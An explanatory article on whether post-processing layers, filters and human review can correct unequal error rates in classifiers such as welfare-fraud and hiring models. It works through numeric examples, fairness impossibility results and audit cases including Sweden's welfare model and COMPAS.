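# Whether Filters and Guardrails Can Correct a Biased Classifier

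## Classifiers, the layers placed on them, and unequal error rates

A classifier is a computer model that assigns an input to a category. Banks use classifiers to sort loan applicants into likely payers and likely defaulters, online platforms use them to separate abusive posts from harmless ones, and welfare agencies use them to flag claims for review. All classifiers make mistakes, and some make more about one group of people than about another. Researchers study this problem as algorithmic bias or algorithmic fairness.

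An organisation that finds such a gap in a classifier it already runs can revise the model or its training data, but this takes time and may be impossible if the model came from a supplier. It can instead add a layer on top of the model, such as a different cut-off, a correction of the outputs, a filter, a rule for refusing certain requests or a person who checks the result. Adding a layer is usually cheaper, but whether it works depends on where the gap comes from and which mistakes matter.

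### From an application to a decision

A welfare agency that cannot check every application for benefits might train a model on past applications that investigators have checked. The model takes a set of features from each new application (income, household size, number of earlier claims) and computes a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the application is to contain a mistake. The agency then picks a threshold, say 0.5, and sends every application that scores above it to an investigator. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes most automated decision systems as following this sequence of features, prediction and threshold.

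The threshold reflects a judgement about how much harm each kind of error does. If flagging an honest applicant does as much harm as missing a mistaken application, the best threshold on an accurate probability is one half, as the textbook chapter *Classification* explains. If wrongful flags do more harm, the threshold should be higher, which spares more honest applicants but lets more mistakes through.

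A single threshold for everybody makes sense only if a score means the same thing for everybody. This property is called calibration. If the scores are calibrated, about 70 in 100 applicants who score 0.7 have made a mistake, whichever group they belong to. Teaching notes from Carnegie Mellon University define calibration in much the same way. A University of Toronto lecture gives an example of a tool that lacks it, COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Women reoffend less often than men with the same COMPAS score, so the score overstates women's risk. Calibration does not guarantee equal error rates, though, and the two can conflict.

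### Counting the errors

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply, and 200 in each group have made a mistake. In the language of classification these 200 are the "positives", because a mistake is what the model looks for; the word implies nothing good. The share of a group that is truly positive is its base rate, here 20% for both groups. The model's flags produce four kinds of result in each group. (The figures are invented.)

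| | A: mistake | A: no mistake | B: mistake | B: no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 80 | 160 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 720 | 40 | 680 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 200 | 800 |

The rates that the rest of the subject turns on come straight from these cells.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (mistaken applications that the model flags) | 120/200 = 60% | 160/200 = 80% |
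| False positive rate (correct applications that the model flags) | 80/800 = 10% | 120/800 = 15% |
| Share flagged | 200/1,000 = 20% | 280/1,000 = 28% |

An honest applicant from group B is 1.5 times as likely to be investigated as an honest applicant from group A. This is a disparity, a difference between groups in a stated rate, and it can be expressed as a ratio (1.5) or as a difference (5 percentage points). The groups' conduct cannot explain it, since their base rates are the same. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed the best-known standard for such cases, "equalised odds", in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). It requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to match across groups, and this model fails on both.

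Two other common checks would have missed the problem. The model makes 160 errors in each group, so its overall error rate is 16% in both. But half of the errors in group A are misses, which may well benefit the applicant, while three quarters of those in group B are wrongful flags. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) warns of this pattern, in which errors that help one group offset errors that harm another. An agency that checked only how often flags are right would also see little wrong, because 60% of flags are right in group A and 57% in group B.

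Sweden's Social Insurance Agency ran a real model of this kind on parents who claimed compensation for staying at home with a sick child. In *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports analysed 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had drawn the other 1,047 at random. The random sample made a four-cell table possible because it gave estimates of each group's size and base rate. Those estimates made it possible to estimate the mistakes among people the model never flagged, which can't be done from a list of flagged cases alone.

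Women in the random sample made no more mistakes than men. Among applicants who had made no mistakes, the model was more than 1.7 times as likely to select women as men, and 2.4 times as likely to select people of foreign background as people of Swedish background. It was also more likely to miss men who had made mistakes than women who had. The absolute rates were small, since the model selected about one applicant in 190, and the data are old. Computer Weekly reported in *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* that the agency stopped using the model during an inspection by the data protection authority that began in June 2025.

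### Where the gap comes from

Lighthouse Reports never obtained the Swedish model, so it could not say why the model erred as it did. The usual causes of such errors are well known, and Barocas and Selbst (2015) described them in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* for the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Their account applies to benefits as well as hiring.

The training examples may be skewed. If an employer's records contain few older workers, and those who excel have different backgrounds from the younger majority, a model trained on those records will learn the signs of success in younger workers and undervalue the signs that matter for older ones. Similarly, a benefits model trained mostly on data from group A learns group A's patterns.

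The labels may be wrong. A label is the recorded answer from which the model learns, here "mistake" or "no mistake". *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) gives the example of a factory where supervisors watch one group of workers more closely and so observe more errors in it. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 applicants in each group make mistakes, but investigators check every application from group B and only half of those from group A. If the agency records unchecked applications as correct, its records will show 200 mistakes per 1,000 applicants in B and about 100 in A. A model trained on them will rate group B as about twice as risky.

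This source of bias is especially awkward because the "mistake" column in the table comes from the same records, so every rate computed from it has the same fault. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) adds that nobody can detect label bias from the data alone, because it is a mismatch between what the label records and what the user wanted to predict. For instance, a well-known American health algorithm learned from patients' costs when the hospitals wanted to know their needs. Baumann notes that fewer Black patients received support as a result.

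The features may carry less information about one group. Barocas and Selbst point to employers who rely on the reputation of an applicant's university. These employers overlook skilled people who studied elsewhere, and members of some protected groups attend the favoured universities less often. In benefits claims, monthly payslips are a good record of a salaried parent's income but a poor one for a parent with irregular work. The scores of honest and mistaken applicants then overlap more among irregular workers, so a threshold separates them less accurately.

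Finally, deleting the column for sex or ethnicity does little, because innocuous features can stand in for group membership. Visiting the website Pinterest, for example, is only weakly related to being female, but *Classification* shows that many such weak traces together can identify a person's group with high accuracy, so a model can infer the deleted attribute from them. Some of these stand-ins are also useful predictors. The company Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was among the best predictors of how soon an employee would quit, but dropped it because residential segregation ties distance to race.

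A British case shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart from outside. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a classifier on requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, a state benefit. The official record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes a model that learns from the outcomes of past requests and estimates the probability of fraud. The department's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports that in the year to March 2025 the model referred requests from non-UK nationals to staff 2.27 times as often as requests from UK nationals. Yet the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, records in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it was assured that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor in the model.

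Both statements can be true. Other details of a claim may stand in for nationality, or fraudulent requests may share details with honest requests from foreigners, as DWP suggests can happen. The department also found that staff refused payment after a referral about equally often in both groups. But if the same share of referrals is wrong in both groups, the group referred 2.27 times as often per request is also wrongly referred about 2.27 times as often. DWP published no false positive rates, and it counts a referral as right when its own staff refuse the payment.

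### Where a remedy can act

Someone who wants to narrow the gap can intervene at five points between the raw data and the final decision:

1. The training data. Developers can give examples unequal weight, so that group and outcome are no longer associated (reweighting), or add collected, altered or synthetic examples for groups the model handles badly (data augmentation). Cofone, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, recommends altering the data over hiding the protected attribute, since other information will act as a proxy for whatever one hides.
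2. The training itself. Developers can change what the learning procedure optimises, for example by adding a penalty for unequal error rates.
3. The outputs. Post-processing changes a trained model's scores or decisions, for instance with a separate threshold for each group. In the method of Hardt and colleagues, whoever designs the correction needs past cases with known outcomes and group membership. Once it is in place, it needs only each new person's score and group.
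4. A separate filter. A moderation filter is a second classifier, which blocks or flags content that it classes as harmful. A rule that makes a language model refuse certain requests does a similar job.
5. A human reviewer, who sees some or all of the cases and can overturn the model's result.

Changing the data or the training produces a new model. Post-processing, filters, refusal rules and human review leave the original classifier, or base model, unchanged. Each is a layer placed on top of the base model that changes, blocks or reviews decisions without retraining. Organisations combine the two approaches. DWP, for example, calls the human decision behind every referral its "ultimate safeguard", and it also announced that it would retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

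### Two meanings of "guardrail"

People who sell and regulate AI systems often use the word "guardrails" for two different kinds of layer. One stops harmful content, such as threats, slurs or instructions for a crime. The other is meant to make decisions fair between groups.

Suppose the welfare agency uses a language model to write the letters that tell flagged applicants about their investigation, and a moderation filter to check them. The filter blocks every insulting or threatening letter and passes every decent one, and a clerk rewrites the blocked letters. Even with this perfect filter, 120 honest applicants in group B receive a letter, compared with 80 in group A. The false positive rates remain 15% and 10% because the filter acts on text produced after the classifier has flagged the applicant. A content filter can change these rates only if its output affects the decision about whom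 to investigate, and even then it brings its own error rates.

### What to test

A tester can check the claim that a guardrail makes a classifier fair by measuring whether the whole system, meaning the base model and everything on top of it, has more equal error rates between groups after the agency adds the guardrail, and who is made worse off. The tester counts true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for each group before and after the change. Any gap between groups that remains or newly appears is the residual disparity.

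Whether review removes the disparity depends on which decision the tester counts. Reviewers who never err would clear all 200 honest applicants whom the model flagged, so nobody in either group would wrongly lose a benefit, and the disparity in wrongful denials would disappear. But 120 honest people in group B and 80 in group A would still have been investigated needlessly. The misses would also stay at 80 in group A and 40 in group B, because nobody reviews applications that the model did not flag.

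The Swedish agency defended its model by arguing that wrongful selection is no disadvantage when a human investigator always makes the final decision. The strength of that defence depends on how an investigation affects people. DWP reports that a referral delays payment of an approved advance by a median of one day, while Lighthouse Reports describes investigations in European welfare systems that can leave recipients without money for food and rent. Where investigations can have that effect, a tester should count the flag itself as a harm.

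A layer that equalizes false positive rates can still leave the agency or honest applicants worse off. Suppose the agency raises the threshold for group B until only 80 of the group's 800 honest applicants are flagged, and 140 of the 200 mistaken applications still exceed it. The false positive rates are now equal at 10%. Forty honest people are better off, and the agency misses 20 mistakes that it used to catch. It could instead have lowered the threshold for group A until the model flagged 120 honest people there too. The false positive rates would then be equal at 15%, with 40 more honest people under investigation and nobody in group B any better off. Hardt and colleagues want the burden of poor classification to fall on the decision maker, who can respond by collecting better data and building a more accurate model. Lowering the threshold for group A gives the agency much less reason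 to do so, since it catches more mistakes and honest applicants bear much of the burden.

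## Measuring the disparity before and after a repair

### Choosing what to measure

Before seeing any results, the tester should decide which harm matters, which error rate measures it, which groups to compare and how large a gap counts, because a repair that fails on one measure may well succeed on another.

Testers usually choose which rate to compare between groups based on the harm they want to prevent. If the harm is needless investigation of honest applicants, they compare false positive rates. If a hospital's classifier decides who gets extra care, the harm is overlooking sick patients, so they compare true positive rates. In hiring, nobody learns how rejected applicants would have done the job, so testers often compare selection rates, the share of each group that the model picks. They can calculate these without knowing which decisions were right, but the results don't distinguish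 wrong decisions from right ones.

Comparing one characteristic at a time can miss a disparity. Suppose a model wrongly flags 20% of honest women in group B and of honest men in group A, but 10% of honest men in group B and of honest women in group A. If these four sets of people are equally large, the false positive rate is 15% for men, women, group A and group B, and the gap appears only when sex and group are considered together.

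American employment regulators may look into a hiring process when a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's. Researchers often accept a difference of less than 10 percentage points. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) describes this threshold as a research convention with no legal force. Neither rule suits every case. The ratio is more informative for a classifier that rarely flags anyone. The Swedish benefits model, for example, selected so few applicants that no gap between large groups could come near 10 points, however lopsided its choices.

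### Measuring the parts and the whole

The tester should measure the base model alone, the filter or guardrail alone, and the two together. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) showed that classifiers that are each fair in isolation can form an unfair system, and that a system can be fair even when its parts seem unfair.

The benefits model from the first section wrongly flags 80 of 800 honest applicants in group A and 120 of 800 in group B. Suppose the agency adds a second classifier that re-examines every flag and cancels 20 of the wrongful flags in A and 60 in B. The second classifier favours group B when measured alone, but the two classifiers together leave 60 wrongful flags in each group, or 7.5% of its honest applicants.

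Now the supplier improves the base model so that it wrongly flags only 80 people in group B, the same number as in group A. The layer still cancels a quarter of the wrongful flags in A and half of those in B, which leaves 60 in A and 40 in B, so the system is less equal even though the base model is fairer. *Practical Compositional Fairness* (2019) warns of this case and recommends simulating an improvement to one component and measuring its effect on the whole system before building the improvement.

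The measurement should also include human decisions. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audited seven stages of hiring at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency, including software, staff discretion and employers' choices. Overall outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but they hid substantial disparities.

### Why no repair passes every test

Even a tester with perfect data will usually find some measure on which the groups still differ. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a model can meet three requirements at once only if the groups have the same base rate or the model predicts perfectly. The first is that scores are calibrated in each group. The second is that truly positive people have the same average score in each group, and the third is that truly negative people do as well.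 The last two are the equivalent of equal error rates for scores.

The proof works with small numbers. Take 100 applicants from each group, and let 20 in group A and 50 in group B have made a mistake. If the scores are calibrated, ten people who score 0.7 include seven who made a mistake, and their scores also add up to seven. The same holds at every score, so the scores in a whole group add up to the number of mistaken applicants in it. Call the average score of honest applicants *x* and that of mistaken applicants *y*, and require both to be the same in the two groups. Then:

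- Group A: 80*x* + 20*y* = 20, which simplifies to 4*x* + *y* = 1
- Group B: 50*x* + 50*y* = 50, which simplifies to *x* + *y* = 1

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 3*x* = 0, so *x* is 0 and *y* is 1. This means every honest applicant scores 0 and every mistaken one scores 1, which no real model achieves. If the base rates had been equal, the two equations would have been identical, and many values of *x* and *y* would have satisfied them. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three requirements can hold even approximately only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

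Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a matching result for yes-or-no decisions. For these, the counterpart of calibration is that the same share of flags is right in each group. With *p* for the base rate and *v* for the share of flags that are right, the rates obey

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × true positive rate.

Suppose the model catches 60% of mistaken applicants in both groups, and 60% of its flags are right in both. In group A, it catches 12 of the 20 mistaken applicants with 20 flags, so it wrongly flags 8 of the 80 honest people, or 10%. In group B, it catches 30 of the 50 mistaken applicants with 50 flags, so it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 honest people, or 40%. The fourfold gap comes entirely from the first factor, the ratio of mistaken to honest applicants, which is 0.25 in A and 1 in B.

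This arithmetic lay behind the dispute over COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. The developer replied that a high rating was correct about equally often for both groups. Chouldechova showed that the two findings go together, because the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. Equalizing the false positive rates while keeping high ratings equally reliable would have meant missing around 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. She thought it might sometimes be better to give up equal reliability.

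The theorems assume that people's behaviour is fixed. Penn and Patty (2026) drop that assumption in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* and describe how to remove the conflict by equalising the error rates, then adjusting fines or rewards until both groups comply equally often, which makes their base rates equal. But the same decision may then have to carry a larger fine for one group than for the other, which moves the unequal treatment from the classification to the penalty.

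The claim that "the bias is gone" always refers to one measure of bias, and a supplier who makes it should say which. Someone has to choose that measure, as officials in Amsterdam did for their welfare model. The choice can't be settled mathematically, because it depends on which errors do the most harm.

### Small groups

Measured rates also vary by chance, and intersections of groups are often small. Suppose a test sample contains 40 honest women from group B, and the model flags six of them. Their false positive rate is 15%, but another 40 women would give a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the sample reasonably well. The simplest method starts from the standard error,

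√(0.15 × 0.85 / 40) ≈ 0.056,

and goes 1.96 standard errors, or 11 percentage points, in each direction. The interval runs from 4% to 26%. Wilson's method, which is more reliable for so few people, gives 7% to 29%. Either way, the true rate could be lower than group A's 10% or more than twice as high. For 800 honest applicants with the same rate, the interval would be about 13% to 18%.

Suppose a repair reduces the six flags to four. The rate falls from 15% to 10% and the gap with group A disappears, but that is a difference of only two people, and the new interval still runs from 4% to 23%. The true positive rate is even less certain, because at a base rate of 20% the same sample would contain only about ten women who had made mistakes, and each one would change that rate by 10 points.

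Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates that if a model refuses 90% of people overall, a standard test cannot detect that a group of fewer than 35 people is disadvantaged, even if the model refuses all of them. A fixed limit on the gap doesn't account for this, because it is the same for a group of ten as for a group of 10,000.

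Very small groups can even reverse the conclusion about whether a repair worked. Narla applied group-specific thresholds to a model trained on the COMPAS data, to equalise how often it predicted reoffending across racial groups. Among groups with at least 30 defendants, the gap between the highest and lowest prediction rates shrank from 39 to 19 percentage points. When all groups were included, the gap appeared to grow from 55 to 71 points, because the extreme rates came from groups with only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant in the test set.

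A pass or fail verdict is especially likely to change when the interval contains the limit. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes audits that ran the same models under different numerical settings, with a limit of 5 percentage points. In one comparison, the verdict changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the interval contained the limit and in none of the 43 where it did not.

A gap that is not statistically significant may still be real. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends reporting groups with such gaps as unresolved, then collecting more data, pooling similar groups or examining how the procedure treats them. In *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, Fan and Wang (2026) propose responding to a measured gap by repairing it, collecting more data, monitoring it or doing nothing. The choice depends on the size of the gap, the uncertainty, the number of people in the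 group and the drawbacks of acting or waiting. This seems more sensible than a single cut-off, although the organisation must still decide how much evidence is enough.

### Biased records

More data will not help if the records are wrong. In the earlier example of uneven checking, each group has 200 mistakes per 1,000 applicants, but the agency's records miss half of those in group A and none in group B. Suppose a repaired model flags 60% of the recorded mistakes and 10% of the applications recorded as correct in both groups, so that it satisfies equalised odds when measured against the records. In group B, where the records are accurate, it wrongly flags 80 of 800 honest people. In group A, it flags 90 of the 900 applications recorded as correct, but 100 of those 900 contain mistakes that nobody checked. If the agency chose at random which applications to check, the unrecorded mistakes resemble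 the recorded ones, so the model flags about 60 of them and only about 30 honest people. The true false positive rates are therefore 10% in group B and under 4% in group A, which makes an honest applicant from group B about 2.7 times as likely to face investigation.

To discover this, the tester needs evidence from outside the records. Sariola, Button and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Fairness* (2026), used an audit study, in which researchers send employers applications from made-up people who differ only in the characteristic under test. Researchers had sent 40,208 résumés for 13,371 American job openings, varying the applicant's age. Employers called back 19% of the young applicants and 14% of the older ones. Since the résumés were otherwise comparable, the difference measures discrimination.

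Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict the callbacks and tried a common repair, deleting older applicants without a callback from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. They then compared false positives, which benefit the applicant here because the model recommends someone employers would not have called, according to the labels. Before the repair, a random forest model's false positive rate was 3.8 percentage points higher for young applicants. Afterward, it seemed to be 3.1 points higher for older ones, as if the repair had slightly overshot.

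Next they corrected the labels used for testing. They estimated how much each applicant's age had affected the chance of a callback, and changed the most affected labels until callback rates were equal. Measured against these labels, the same repaired random forest still favoured young applicants by 4.2 points. A neural network with the same repair favoured them by 9.5 points, the source of the paper's headline figure of about 10%. When the researchers corrected the training labels too, the random forest's gap fell to 1.7 points.

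The corrected labels are estimates, and nobody knows how well the fictional applicants would have done the job. The models ranked applicants only a little better than chance, and the data cover one kind of discrimination. But the change of sign is hard to dismiss, because only the labels changed, not the model or its predictions. Annotators who misjudge a dialect create a similar problem for tests of moderation filters.

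Accuracy needs checking alongside fairness because a tool that picks applicants at random has equal error rates in every group. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) makes this point about résumé screening, where a tool may appear unbiased only because it cannot assess candidates.

### Averages that hide disparities

Pooling decisions that should be analyzed separately can also hide a disparity. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by one supplier, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position scored their results and recommended applicants who scored above 0.5.

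Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90. That passes the four-fifths test, as the supplier's researchers had reported. Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race, and they corrected for the number of tests because hundreds of tests will produce some false positives by chance.

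By this standard, 10.6% of the positions tested had adverse impact on Black applicants, and these positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants the figures were 5.3% and 15%. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most favoured group in those positions, about 40,000 more applications would have gone forward.

Grouping positions by occupation still hid most of the problem. These are the results for Black applicants in five occupations:

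| Occupation | Positions tested | Combined ratio | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 64 | 0.94 | 3.1% |
| Business and finance | 115 | 0.83 | 13.9% |
| Management | 34 | 0.87 | 14.7% |
| Computing and mathematics | 48 | 0.81 | 16.7% |
| Architecture and engineering | 8 | 0.65 | 25.0% |

Architecture and engineering is the only occupation that falls below 0.8 as a whole, and it contains eight positions. Computing passes as an occupation, but one in six of its positions fails. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. The average of the two looks fair, but that doesn't help a Black applicant who wants a job in finance.

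The supplier aimed to remove bias from every model before use, so these disparities in selection remained after a remedy. But without data on job performance, Bommasani and colleagues could not compute error rates or determine whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. Most applicants did not state their race, so the study probably undercounted the affected positions. The study still shows that a tester should examine each decision that a person actually faces. Official guidance for New York City's law on hiring algorithms appears to allow an audit that instead merges one supplier's data across employers.

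### What to report

A useful report gives each rate for each group before and after the repair, with intervals. The table below does this for the example in the first section, where the agency raises the threshold for group B. Each group has 800 honest and 200 mistaken applicants. The 95% intervals are in brackets, and the gap is group B's rate minus group A's, in percentage points.

| Rate | Stage | Group A | Group B | Gap |
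|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Before | 10% (8 to 12) | 15% (13 to 18) | 5 (2 to 8) |
| | After | 10% (8 to 12) | 10% (8 to 12) | 0 (−3 to 3) |
| True positive rate | Before | 60% (53 to 67) | 80% (74 to 85) | 20 (11 to 29) |
| | After | 60% (53 to 67) | 70% (63 to 76) | 10 (1 to 19) |
| Share of flags that are right | Before | 60% (53 to 67) | 57% (51 to 63) | −3 (−12 to 6) |
| | After | 60% (53 to 67) | 64% (57 to 70) | 4 (−6 to 13) |

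The repair has closed the gap in false positive rates to within about 3 points and halved the gap in true positive rates. If the layer makes its own decisions, as a filter or reviewer does, the table also needs rows for the layer alone. Intersections of groups need their own columns, with the number of people used to calculate each rate.

The separate rates matter because a repair can close the gap between groups and still have unwanted effects. In one of Narla's tests, a model of loan defaults flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as the richest. Group-specific thresholds brought the ratio to 0.97, but they also raised the share of borrowers flagged from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, when only 20% of borrowers in the data defaulted. The ratio alone would not show this rise, part of which came from a change Narla made at the same time to how the method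 weighed errors.

The report should also state where the test cases came from and who decided the correct answer for each one. The test cases should not include any used to train the base model or fit the layer, since both can look better on data used to build them.

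## What a layer can and cannot change

How much a layer can repair depends mostly on the information it receives. The benefits model in the first section wrongly flags 120 of 800 honest applicants in group B, or 15%, compared with 10% in group A. To bring group B down to 10%, a layer has to cancel 40 of those wrongful flags. It will also cancel some of the group's 160 correct flags, but fewer the better it can distinguish them from the wrongful ones.

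| Information the layer receives | Which of B's flags it cancels | Correct flags lost | True positive rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's decision and the person's group | A third, at random | 53 | 53% |
| The score as well | Those with the lowest scores | 20 | 70% |
| The whole application | Those with a feature that often misleads the model | 10 | 75% |

The first row follows from the model's error rates. The second row is the raised threshold from the first section, and the third is another invented case.

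### Layers that receive only the decision

A layer that receives only the model's yes-or-no decision and the person's group has two settings per group: the probability that it flags someone the model flagged, and the probability that it flags someone the model cleared. Within each group, it can leave every decision alone, reverse every decision, flag everybody, flag nobody, or mix these four policies at random.

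Each policy has a false positive rate and a true positive rate, which can be plotted as a point on a chart with the false positive rate along the bottom and the true positive rate up the side. Flagging nobody gives the bottom left corner, and flagging everybody gives the top right. The model's own rates give a third point, and reversing all its decisions gives a fourth. Hardt and colleagues proved that the layer can reach every point inside the four-sided figure with these corners, and no others.

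Take a model with these rates:

| | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 10% |
| Group B | 80% | 20% |

The layer cannot raise group B's true positive rate without wrongly flagging more people. To catch 90% of B's mistaken applications, as the model does in A, it would have to flag half the people in B whom the model cleared. Because it would pick them at random, B's false positive rate would rise to 60%.

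It can still achieve equalised odds by reversing one in eight of group A's decisions at random:

- True positive rate: 7/8 × 90% + 1/8 × 10% = 80%
- False positive rate: 7/8 × 10% + 1/8 × 90% = 20%

If group A has 800 honest and 200 mistaken applicants, wrongful flags rise from 80 to 160 and misses from 20 to 40. Nine in ten of the reversed decisions had been correct, and group B's results do not change.

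The randomness is hard to avoid. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, prove that a classifier which always gives the same answer to the same input can satisfy equalised odds only under restrictive conditions on the data. But random decisions cause problems too, which Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) discuss in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* Two identical applicants can get different results, and nobody can give them a reason for the difference. Random decisions also make it harder to hold anyone accountable, and people accept them less readily as the stakes rise.

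### Layers that receive the score

As the threshold falls, the model flags more people, and the true and false positive rates both rise. These pairs of rates trace a line on the chart called the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. A layer that receives scores can pick any point on each group's curve by choosing a threshold. It can also reach points between two thresholds by choosing at random which one to apply to each person.

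Access to the classifier's scores helps because the layer can first cancel the flags most likely to be wrong. Suppose that a higher threshold for group B would give a false positive rate of 10% and a true positive rate of 65%. Without scores, the layer would have to cancel half of the group's flags at random to reach 10%, and the true positive rate would fall to 40%. A lower threshold might catch 90% of mistaken applications at a false positive rate of 35%, compared with 60% for a layer without scores.

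However, a new threshold only moves a group along its curve. Weerts and colleagues stress that it cannot raise the curve, whose height depends on how well the scores separate honest from mistaken applicants. If group A's curve lies above group B's everywhere, the layer can equalise both error rates only by making A's decisions as inaccurate as B's. More generally, Hardt and colleagues describe how, at each false positive rate, the best true positive rate that all groups can share is that of the group with the lowest curve.

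If the two groups' ROC curves cross, a separate threshold for each group can put both at the crossing point without any randomness, although the false positive rate there may be unacceptably high. Equalising only the true positive rate is easier and requires just one fixed threshold per group, as long as the scores are fine-grained enough.

*From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) starts from scores that are calibrated in each group. It shows that a single threshold for everyone cannot in general make flags equally reliable across groups. If the scores are reasonably well behaved, separate thresholds can equalise either the share of flags that are right or the share of clearances that are right, but generally not both. A layer that can pass some cases to another decision maker can equalise both shares and both error rates, but only among the cases it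 keeps. The impossibility theorems still apply to the whole process.

### The levelling-down objection

The one-in-eight correction makes group A worse off without helping group B. Philosophers call this levelling down, and many regard it as a strong objection to valuing equality for its own sake. The objection is especially hard to answer in medicine. If a test detects a disease less reliably in group B, deliberately misdiagnosing some patients in group A helps no one.

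The main reply is Hardt and colleagues' argument about incentives, introduced in the first section. Under equalised odds, the agency cannot benefit from its accuracy in group A until it does equally well in group B. Suppose the agency improves the model until it catches 85% of B's mistaken applications and wrongly flags 15% of B's honest applicants. The layer then needs to reverse only one in sixteen of A's decisions, and errors fall from 200 to 150 per 1,000 applicants in both groups. Without the requirement, the same work would have reduced errors only in group B.

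This reply assumes that the agency minds the extra errors and can reduce them. The first assumption is doubtful when the errors fall mostly on honest applicants. As for the second, Weerts and colleagues note that better predictions for the disadvantaged group may be impossible with the available data. In that case, people in group A suffer for an incentive that has no effect.

One can also defend equal error rates as something the agency owes to both groups, whether or not anyone benefits. Lazar and Stone, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, hold instead that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve that accuracy without unreasonably compromising predictions for the advantaged group. On this view, the agency failed by neglecting group B, and random errors in group A do not correct that.

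The objection is weaker when people compete for a fixed number of places. If an employer can interview only 50 candidates, turning down one from group A frees a place that may go to someone in group B. Benefit checks do not usually work like this, since wrongly investigating one person spares nobody else.

A minimum standard for every group would avoid levelling down. The agency might require a true positive rate of at least 85% and a false positive rate of at most 15%. Group A already meets this standard. No layer that receives only decisions can bring group B up to it, so the agency would need more information about those applicants or a better model. A minimum standard seems more useful than requiring equality even when it makes results worse for one group, although someone still has to choose the minimum.

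### Filters that work in one direction

Many layers can change decisions in only one direction. A reviewer who checks flagged applications can cancel a flag but never adds one. The effect of such a layer is simple to calculate:

- New false positive rate = old false positive rate × share of wrongful flags that the layer lets stand
- New true positive rate = old true positive rate × share of correct flags that the layer lets stand

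Suppose the agency adds a filter to the model from the first section. In both groups, the filter removes half of the wrongful flags and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate before | 10% | 15% | 5 points | 1.5 |
| False positive rate after | 5% | 7.5% | 2.5 points | 1.5 |
| True positive rate before | 60% | 80% | 20 points | 1.33 |
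| True positive rate after | 54% | 72% | 18 points | 1.33 |

An honest applicant from group B is still 1.5 times as likely to face an investigation as one from group A, even though the filter's supplier could truthfully say that it halved the gap in false positive rates. A filter that is equally accurate for both groups shrinks the difference between the rates but not their ratio. To make the rates equal, the filter would have to let only a third of the wrongful flags in group B stand, compared with half in group A. It would therefore need an offsetting bias, like that of the second classifier in the previous section.

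The filter also cannot fix a miss, because it never receives the applications that the model cleared. It adds a miss whenever it cancels a correct flag, and here misses rise from 80 to 92 in group A and from 40 to 56 in group B.

A layer that only adds flags has the opposite limits. Suppose a second check flags a quarter of the mistaken applications that the model missed, along with 5% of the honest ones it cleared. Misses fall from 80 to 60 in group A and from 40 to 30 in group B, so group A still has twice as many. Wrongful flags rise from 80 to 116 in A and from 120 to 154 in B. Similarly, moderation filters that can only block posts can catch abuse that an earlier classifier let through, but they cannot restore a harmless post that it removed.

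### Fair parts in an unfair whole

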